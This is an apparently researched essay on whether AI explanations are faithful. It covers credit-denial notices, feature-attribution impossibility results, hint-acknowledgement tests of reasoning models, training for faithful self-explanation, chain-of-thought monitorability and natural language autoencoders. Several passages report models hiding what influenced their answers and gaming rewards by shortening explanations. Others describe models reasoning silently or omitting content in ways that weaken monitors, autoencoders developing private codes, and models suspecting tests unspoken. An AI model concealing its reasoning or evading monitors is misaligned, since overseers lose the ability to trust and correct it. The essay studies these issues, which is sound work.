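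The purpose of the law largely settles which reference profile to use. Notices are meant to show applicants where they fell short, so the comparison should be with somebody who only just qualified. The method allows this, although its published illustration uses a profile favourable on every factor. The official guidance is less decisive, because one of its two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, while the other uses the average of all applicants.

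There is no settled way to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share under the bank's method | Fall in risk if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
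| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would cite late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the record of heavy credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, and they leave the other two components of the measure to future work.

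Accurate notices may now matter more for detecting discrimination. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), the CFPB will stop using statistical analysis of lending outcomes to identify discrimination under the main credit law. Lenders must still send notices, a requirement originally intended in part to discourage deliberate discrimination by making them state their reasons.

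### When good properties do not answer the question

An applicant might ask a more specific question, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve her chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a popular group of explainers can be useless for this. The group includes SHAP and integrated gradients, and its members have two properties that researchers usually consider strengths:

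- **Completeness:** the importance scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output on a chosen set of baseline inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose two loan models use income as their only input, and both give a 0.6 chance of approval at an income of $50,000 and 0.3 at a baseline income of $20,000. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its importance to be 0.3 in both models. But around $50,000, the first model's output could be rising with income while the second's is falling. An applicant who sees only the 0.3 can't tell which model was used.

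The general theorem concerns anyone who uses these scores to decide between two possible behaviours near an input, for instance whether the output rises or falls. Sensitivity is how often they correctly detect one behaviour, and specificity is how often they correctly recognise the other, each taken for the least favourable model:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any importance score, some model has both, because its outputs farther from the input can vary to produce the required total.

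The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the case in question, with some of the baseline lying outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to include the counterexamples the proof needs, as reasonably large neural networks are. The theorem doesn't hold for linear models, and it wouldn't hold if a lender built its model so that a higher income could never count against anyone.

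The theorem is about the worst-case model, so trained models could be much easier to explain. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and checked whether explanation methods could tell if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

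Correlated inputs cause a further difficulty, because no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering the specific question directly by running the model many times on slightly altered inputs. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms. The method requires someone to state the question first, and it assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

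### Is faithfulness ill-defined?

Some researchers conclude from the disagreement between measures that faithfulness is the wrong goal. Shanklin and colleagues quote researchers who doubt whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal". Those researchers studied graph neural networks, which process data about connections. If the most faithful explanation changes with the measure, calling an explanation faithful tells a user very little.

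Shanklin and colleagues think the word needs to be made specific for each use, just as "the best route to the station" depends on whether someone is walking or driving. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) describes how many popular explainers give importance to inputs that have no statistical association with what the model predicts. For example, room temperature may be unrelated to whether a patient has a fever, but a model could use it to correct the reading from a skin thermometer. A high score for room temperature would be right in an explanation of the model but misleading in an explanation of fever.

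This second view is more convincing for measures of behaviour, because their disagreements often make sense once the question is clear. But Shanklin and colleagues' framework covers only measures that compare a model's outputs, so none of the eight they rewrite can detect a difference in mechanism when the outputs are the same. They accept that people could also disagree about whether faithfulness concerns behaviour or internal computation. Outputs may be enough for a credit notice but not for a safety audit, though specifying a use doesn't always resolve the disagreement.

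The freedom to specify a measure can also be abused. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing a measure together with the reasons for choosing it, so that outsiders can object. But a lender could try several measures privately, then find a respectable reason for the one that made its notices look best. To prevent this, someone else would have to choose the measure, or the lender would at least have to commit to one before seeing the scores.

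## Do models explain themselves truthfully when trained to score well?

If the lender's model were a language model, the lender could ask it why it refused the applicant. Its reply would be clear, but might have little to do with what caused the refusal, just as carrying the 1 had little to do with how Claude did the sum. Language models learn to explain from text that people wrote, and later training usually rewards replies that people approve of. Neither kind of training compares the explanation with the computation behind the answer.

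In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured or a pattern in the position of the correct options. The cues changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, often don't mention such cues either. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and tested twelve of these models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

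These rates depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young classified 10,276 responses in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A keyword count is weak evidence for this, because a model can mention a hint in its reasoning without crediting it, and a short answer omits most details. But someone who reads only the answers will usually not learn that a hint mattered.

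### The counterfactual mention test

Hint experiments are one form of a more general test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or phrase into the question, ask again in a fresh conversation and record the new answer. If the answer has changed, the insertion was influential.
3. Check whether the model's explanation of the new answer mentions the insertion.

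Sun and colleagues mostly edited the reasoning to test whether the answer depended on it. The mention test checks whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer, so it also works on explanations a model writes after answering.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the language model Qwen2.5-72B read about a man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. At first it was 99.8% confident that the text left this open, explaining that he might be sweeping inside a building. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it was 93.8% confident that he was outdoors, explaining that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. But he was sweeping the ground in both versions, so that can't be what changed the answer. A reader who saw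 only the second version would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

The original score was the share of influential insertions that the explanations mentioned. A model can get 100% by repeating the whole question in every explanation, even though this doesn't show which insertions mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count the insertions that made no difference. Their score, Phi-CCT (phi-correlational counterfactual test), is the correlation, across a set of examples, between whether an insertion was influential and whether the explanation mentioned it, with each recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

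Suppose a model produces these results on 200 insertions:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 70 | 30 |
| Did not change the answer | 20 | 80 |

The correlation is the product of the two kinds of correct case minus the product of the two kinds of error, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

Phi-CCT = (70 × 80 − 30 × 20) ÷ √(100 × 100 × 90 × 110) = 5,000 ÷ 9,950 ≈ 0.50

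The original score for this model would be 0.70. If the model repeated every question in full, the original score would rise to 1.00, but the correlation would disappear because the model would mention harmless insertions as often as influential ones.

Siegel and colleagues prove that a model's expected Phi-CCT can't exceed zero unless its mentions are statistically related to influence. This rules out the crudest ways to game the metric, but mentions can track influence even when the model has no information about what changed its answer. This would happen if unusual words tended both to change answers and to attract comment.

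### Why the training data must be balanced

Phi-CCT scores a whole set of examples, but reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, needs a score for each explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) give an explanation a score of 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out a non-influential one, and 0 otherwise.

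This reward can favour silence, because random insertions rarely change an answer. Compare a model that never mentions an insertion with one that mentions 80% of the influential ones and 10% of the rest:

| Influential insertions | Average reward for silence | Average reward for the second model | Phi-CCT of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.895 | 0.45 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

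When only 50 insertions change the model's answer, the silent model scores higher than the informative one, so training would push a model towards mentioning nothing. Cheah and colleagues therefore built datasets in which half the insertions had changed the model's answer. On these datasets, a model that mentions no insertions scores 0.50 on average, as does one that mentions them all, so a model can score higher only by distinguishing the insertions that changed its answer from those that didn't.

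In the last column, the second model's Phi-CCT is much higher on balanced data, even though the model behaves identically in both rows. Siegel and colleagues had pointed out this side effect of balancing. A model is therefore likely to score higher on a balanced dataset than on one where few insertions matter.

### What training achieved

Cheah and colleagues trained two fairly small language models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using two kinds of inserted text. One was a single random word, such as "smilingly", placed where grammar allowed it. The other, which they call user bias, was a sentence that always favoured a wrong answer, such as "My colleague said the answer is C". The training questions were about whether one sentence follows from another and about everyday social situations. For each question the model wrote 16 explanations, and training made those with above-average rewards more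 likely.

The table gives Phi-CCT for models tested on the kind of insertion they had trained on:

| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | Unseen tasks, before | Unseen tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, user bias | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
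| Qwen, user bias | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Every score rose on familiar tasks, one of them from near zero to 0.664. Cheah and colleagues also emphasise the score of 0.691 on unseen tasks, but that is the best of four results. With random words, both models' scores stayed close to zero on unseen tasks.

Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve scores on the other. The clearest exception in Cheah and colleagues' table of results is Llama, whose score on random words rose from 0.048 to 0.178 after training on user bias. Training on random words left its user-bias score at 0.057. However, they write that the 0.178 shows some transfer in the opposite direction, from random words to user bias, and they read this as a sign that Llama had learned an abstract rule about disclosing influences. Qwen showed no comparable gain in either direction on familiar tasks.

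Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which the model learns from correct outputs. They asked the models to predict, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. For Qwen with random words inserted, the correlation between prediction and truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552. (The paper's text and tables disagree about several other figures.) But when explaining their answers, these models still failed to state the influences and often wrote that the word had not affected the decision, so a model can evidently learn to detect an influence without learning to report it.

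Even the detection may not reflect self-knowledge. Another model trained on the same labels might predict changes in Qwen's answers equally well, just by learning which words tend to matter in such questions. On unseen tasks, Qwen's correlation fell slightly, from 0.139 before training to 0.115 after.

### Checks for gaming

Models trained with reinforcement learning often earn rewards in ways the designers did not intend, so Cheah and colleagues looked for two such ways. One was that a model could copy large parts of the question into its explanation, which would ensure it included the insertion. They measured how many of an explanation's words also appeared in the question, and found no significant increase in this overlap in the cases where the model correctly mentioned an influence.

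A model could also write less, since a short explanation is less likely to mention a harmless insertion by accident. Cheah and colleagues proposed that a systematic difference in length between explanations that mention the insertion and those that don't would be a sign of this shortcut. They found that training shortened the explanations, particularly those that didn't mention it. They call this a "risk-averse" strategy and warn that it may remove context that human overseers need. The checks are evidence against copying, but the shortening looks like a mild case of gaming.

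Neither check considers the content of a mention. In one example, Qwen had to decide whether a cyclist riding down the road was fixing his bike. It answered "No" on its own, but "Maybe" after reading that a colleague had chosen that option. The trained model defended "Maybe" by pointing out that a helmet and a jacket don't imply a repair, then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation earned the full reward, even though it presents the model's reasoning as support for the colleague, when the colleague's opinion had changed the model's answer.

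The opposite mistake also occurs. Asked whether a bike was "robustly" tied to a street sign, one trained model explained that the text contained no information about the "strength or robustness of the tie". The explanation received no credit, apparently because the program that detects mentions did not match "robustness" with "robustly". Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that their program can miss synonyms and paraphrases.

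### Faithfulness or a learned habit?

A model could produce the user-bias results without any insight into its own workings. It sees its new answer before it writes the explanation, so it could simply mention the colleague whenever that answer matches the colleague's suggestion. Because the suggestion is always wrong, a model that gives the same answer has probably followed it, and this rule would earn most of the reward. The rule would also work on any subject, which could be why Qwen did so well on unseen tasks with user bias and so badly with random words. Llama's 0.246 fits this account less well. Scoring the rule on the same questions would show how much of the 0.691 it can account for.

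A model that follows this rule is still more candid than one that never mentions the colleague, which may be enough for some users. But anyone who can see the question and the answer can apply the rule too, so the explanation would add little to what people can learn from inputs and outputs alone (the black-box baseline).

Random words have no such obvious rule, so the scores of 0.536 and 0.404 are more interesting. But the scores fall almost to zero on unseen tasks, so the models may have learned which words matter in two particular kinds of question.

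It is also unclear what the scores measure. Before training, Cheah and colleagues used the original model to label which insertions were influential. The trained model may decide differently, and they warn that its decisions could have drifted towards the old labels, which would raise Phi-CCT without improving disclosure. They did not measure this drift, and they give conflicting descriptions of whether the evaluation used the original model's decisions or the trained model's.

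*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) suggests training models for one kind of faithful explanation and testing them on others, to tell a general ability from a habit. Sun and colleagues found mixed results when they checked whether gains carried over. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Models trained on one-word explanations also improved on longer explanations and unseen classification tasks. However, the one-word targets came from a feature attribution method, so their own faithfulness was uncertain.

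Even a perfect Phi-CCT would concern only the phrases that researchers inserted, so a model could disclose every insertion and still give a false account of everything else. In an example from Cheah and colleagues, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and decides that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert "secretly", the model decides that Jordan wanted to take credit, and a faithful explanation should mention the new word. The test does not show what produced the first answer, a limitation that Cheah and colleagues accept.

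The same limit applies to the refused loan applicant. The lender could change her postcode, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the postcode. But the test itself would show whether the postcode mattered, so the lender wouldn't need to rely on the explanation. Training is more useful if the model also discloses influences that nobody thought to test, and the weak transfer between two kinds of insertion gives some reason to doubt that it will.

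### How readable is written reasoning now?

Developers of the most capable models use a monitor, often another language model, to check written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This is a more modest use than full explanation, since the reasoning can be useful even if it describes the mechanism incompletely, as long as it contains the information the monitor needs. Guan, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) that this kind of monitoring had proven effective but might be fragile.

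One reason to trust written reasoning is that a model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing down its intermediate steps, so a monitor can read at least some of the work. This reason has become weaker. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

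A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. An independent study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks, though this is rough because the model came close to the highest possible score.

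Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI found its models surprisingly bad at this, which it called good news for monitoring. By December, AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

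In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes in network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase models' control over their written reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. If that link holds, ordinary progress will make written reasoning less dependable, even if no developer wants this.

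Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could have solved a problem silently may still honestly describe how it solved it. But OpenAI's more direct evaluations support the same conclusion. According to The Stack, the company's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning. Training pressure on visible reasoning can also make it less informative, an effect reported in a Google safety document that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

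Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to reverse the trend by rewarding a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. Their method needs no labelled examples and no monitor during training, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. Monitorability improved in all three of the test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The reasoning could still carry information about the output in a form people can't read, just as highlights can encode a label. But monitors that read the reasoning also became better at predicting unsafe responses, which is some evidence against this.

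## Does a text that lets us rebuild a model's internal state explain that state?

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can check only what the model writes down, and recent models can do more of their work without writing. Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem by turning a model's activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and Anthropic announced it under the title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Training rewards the explainer for the same score researchers later use to judge it, so the method shows quite directly what happens when explanations are optimised against their own evaluation metric.

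### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a compact code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation and the code is a few sentences of English. The autoencoder has two halves, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both adapted from copies of the model under study:

1. Researchers run a text through the model under study and record its activation h at one layer and one position, scaled to length 1.
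2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with h in place of the numbers that would normally represent one of the words. It writes a description z, usually four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off at the layer that h came from, reads z and produces a guess ĥ at the original activation.

Training tries to make the guess land as close as possible to the original:

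loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts it to reduce this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained. Suppose the average squared distance is 0.50 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions. The fraction is then 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70, about the middle of the range the team reached on three Claude models.

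This loss does not reward readable text. In some early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions became gibberish while the fraction of variance explained went up. They now use two safeguards.

Training begins with a supervised stage. The team cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Before any reinforcement learning, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

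The other safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the word choices that the verbaliser had learned by the end of the supervised start. Its reward is then

reward = −log(reconstruction error) − β × (drift from the starting verbaliser)

where β sets the weight of the penalty.

The initial supervised training also supplies much of the vocabulary used in the explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 saw the texts but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what another model might be computing. The team acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

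*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers began an explainer's training with implausible claims. If the reconstruction score favoured true descriptions, later training should have corrected this. The explainer eventually rebuilt activations nearly as well as a standard one, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. Much of the truth in a normal explainer's descriptions therefore seems to come from how its training began, and training on the reconstruction score does little to preserve it.

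### What the developers found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the couplet about the rabbit to test a description. In the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break, they replaced everything to do with rabbits with a mouse equivalent, so that "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to Claude's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

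This worked about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the team instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme, but the replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a change that affects Claude's output. It is weaker evidence that Claude had been planning to write "rabbit", because that change might make Claude write "mouse" whatever it had planned.

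The team recognised this problem and ran a second experiment. They asked Claude for an odd number but noted in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then edited the description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered Claude with the difference as before. This produced more odd answers than a random push did, although the edit had not mentioned odd numbers. But the result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered Claude's behaviour, and the experiment apparently could not be repeated through Claude's public interface.

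The case in which a model unexpectedly replied in Russian is more convincing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In the Russian conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The team found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

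Anyone with access to that data could confirm the discovery without trusting the descriptions. If the suspicion had been wrong, the team would have lost only the time spent searching. The descriptions have also helped automated auditors find a planted motive, though only in a minority of attempts.

### Hidden codes

A verbaliser and a reconstructor that train together could develop a private code, in which words no longer mean what they appear to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by altering descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order, because the alterations would have disrupted it.

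A reconstruction score that survives translation is not evidence against a code that relies on the text's meaning rather than its wording. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Ohio" whenever the activation encoded Texas, and "Texas" whenever it encoded Ohio, and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. The swap would not affect the score, and neither would translating the text into French, because the translation would preserve the swap.

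Denamganaï proves a general version of this. If someone relabels every description consistently and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who takes the words at face value reads different claims. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't show what a reader will learn from the text.

A complete relabelling is unlikely, because training starts from ordinary English and penalises drift. Partial codes are more of a concern. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the true content of each activation was known. In all five standard runs, the autoencoder developed false wording that its reconstructor depended on. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the false wording lost most of its influence on the score,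 while the true wording kept its influence. The false wording was therefore a convention specific to the autoencoder that developed it.

Denamganaï tried a similar swap on two explainers that Anthropic released for open models. The one for Gemma-3-12B showed signs of a private convention, but the one for Qwen2.5-7B did not.

### Useful descriptions full of false claims

Invented details are a more common problem than codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text the model had been reading. Claims about the theme of the text were right more often than claims about details. If the text was about a royal dynasty, for example, the description might name a king the text never mentioned. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true.

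The team also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, though the trend was noisy. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although one might expect this difference to gradually reduce it.

The trend is worse in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the training on three open models and gave the descriptions to a language model in three roles. As a reader, it saw only the description and answered questions about the original text. As a fact-checker, it compared each claim in the description with the text. As an editor, it counted faults such as repetition and self-contradiction.

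To test whether descriptions conveyed more than a topic, they used pairs of similar texts with opposite answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" would be such a pair, since they disagree about who lent the book. They measured

separation = log(probability of the right answer, given the right description ÷ probability of the same answer, given the other text's description)

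A description that mentions only the lending of a book has a separation of zero. A separation of 1.2 means that the right description makes the right answer about three times as probable as the other description does. During training, the average separation rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 to between 1.2 and 2.4, depending on the model, so the descriptions had become more informative.

But the false claims and writing faults also increased. Lek and colleagues combined the two into an index, which correlated with the fraction of variance explained at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, the third model. These figures compare stages of a single training run, in which many things rise together, so they do not show that better reconstruction causes worse text. Lek and colleagues leave open whether one has to come with the other.

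They also tested the explainers that Anthropic had released:

| Model explained | Correct answers about the text, from the description alone | Claims contradicted or unsupported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

One example shows how a description can be useful even when most of its claims are wrong. The source text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as Gellell, and then his name as Tracy Ellzell. A reader would learn that the passage is about somebody's real name, which is enough to answer many multiple-choice questions, but the description gets the name wrong each time.

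The reconstruction score seems to work in much the same way. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen explainer, changed each to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. If the score depended on a claim, changing it should have lowered the score, but Dingeto detected a drop for only about 2% of the claims.

 

That 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But other checks gave consistent results. The score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the words that carry the content, so it depends on the gist. A probe also recovered specific facts from the activation only about a third as accurately as the gist. The activation apparently lacks many of the details, and the verbaliser, which was first trained on detailed summaries, fills them in.

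Checking a description against the source text does not establish whether it is true of the model's mechanism. "The text mentions a carrot" can be accurate even if the carrot has no effect on what the model writes next, and a description might correctly report a calculation that appears nowhere in the text. Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation from their figures because the text cannot be used to check them. Their results therefore measure only how unreliable the checkable claims are, though this is a reason to distrust the uncheckable ones too.

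### Information that the score cannot reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss, which scores the reconstructor on a single best guess. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point in any of four directions: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The guess must have length 1.

Suppose the reconstructor has no description and guesses "right". The squared distances to the four possibilities are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. Now suppose a true description, "horizontal", rules out up and down. If the reconstructor still guesses "right", the squared distances are 0 and 4, which again average 2. No other guess does better, so the description has halved the number of possibilities without reducing the average error.

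The general rule is

lowest average error = 2 − 2 × (length of the average of the remaining possibilities)

Adding two further descriptions to their example shows what the loss does reward:

| Description | Remaining directions | Length of their average | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | 0.71 | 0.59 |
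| "Right" | Right | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" are equally informative, because each rules out two of the four directions. Only "right or up" improves the score, because right and up are closer together than left and right.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise mixed in, and the reconstructor must estimate the noise. Suppose the activation points right, and the noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5), almost as close to up as to right. With the amount of noise in their example, the best estimate without a description lies between right and up, with a squared error of about 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up and reduces the error to about 0.01, so it now earns a reward.

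Flow-NLA adds up such errors over many levels of noise:

reward = −½ × (squared error in the estimated noise, summed over noise levels)

Most of the useful signal comes from intermediate noise levels, because the description would be unnecessary if there were little noise, and the original problem would return if there were only noise.

The table compares Flow-NLA with the ordinary method as Lek and colleagues ran it:

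| Model | Method | Correct answers about the text | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

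Flow-NLA conveys about as much as the ordinary method with fewer false claims, which suggests that explanations can become more useful without confabulation rising as much. Most claims still lack support, however. Late in training, the share of bad claims was near or below its level after the supervised start, so Flow-NLA mainly prevents the deterioration that the ordinary method causes. Its reward still depends on predicting the activation, and Lek and colleagues accept that this reward may favour unsupported wording and does not guarantee faithfulness to the mechanism.

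### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to any use of reconstruction as a test of explanation, so a better reconstruction objective would not satisfy them. They argue that a description can identify an activation without being right about what the activation does. In their example, a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently.

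The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the part about "sorry" and "unfortunately" alone. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing that part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the rebuilt activation. The score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, not whether the text is right about the activation's purpose.

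In the developers' deletion experiment, true claims mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones. This does not show that the text explains the model's internal state, because every claim was about the source text rather than what the model was doing with it. Šekrst and Geld also point out that false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. We would expect both results if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning, since true claims are usually the closest.

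The steering experiments are a better reply, because changing "reward" to "penalty" changed what Claude did. Šekrst and Geld answer that this evidence came from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the result shows that the state affects Claude's choice, but not whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers.

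Their argument seems right about what a high score can prove. But they overstate it when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to claims about what a state does, since they accept elsewhere that such claims can change the reconstruction. If an activation contains information about a coming rhyme, mentioning the rhyme should help rebuild the activation. How often true claims about a model's processing help more than false ones is an empirical question that the deletion experiment did not test.

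Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat the score as proof either. They read the descriptions for recurring themes, which they take as hypotheses and check by other means. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Claude ignored it and gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and a diagram of its internal parts supported this.

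Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is "sound exactly where it is least needed", because researchers can check a rhyme or a sum but have no independent record of a hidden aim. Their main example is the claim that Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. The developers compared tests with ordinary use, steered Claude towards and away from such suspicion, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The descriptions of Claude's internal state mentioned testing more or less often, broadly as predicted. Šekrst and Geld think this shows that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but that it might represent an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested.

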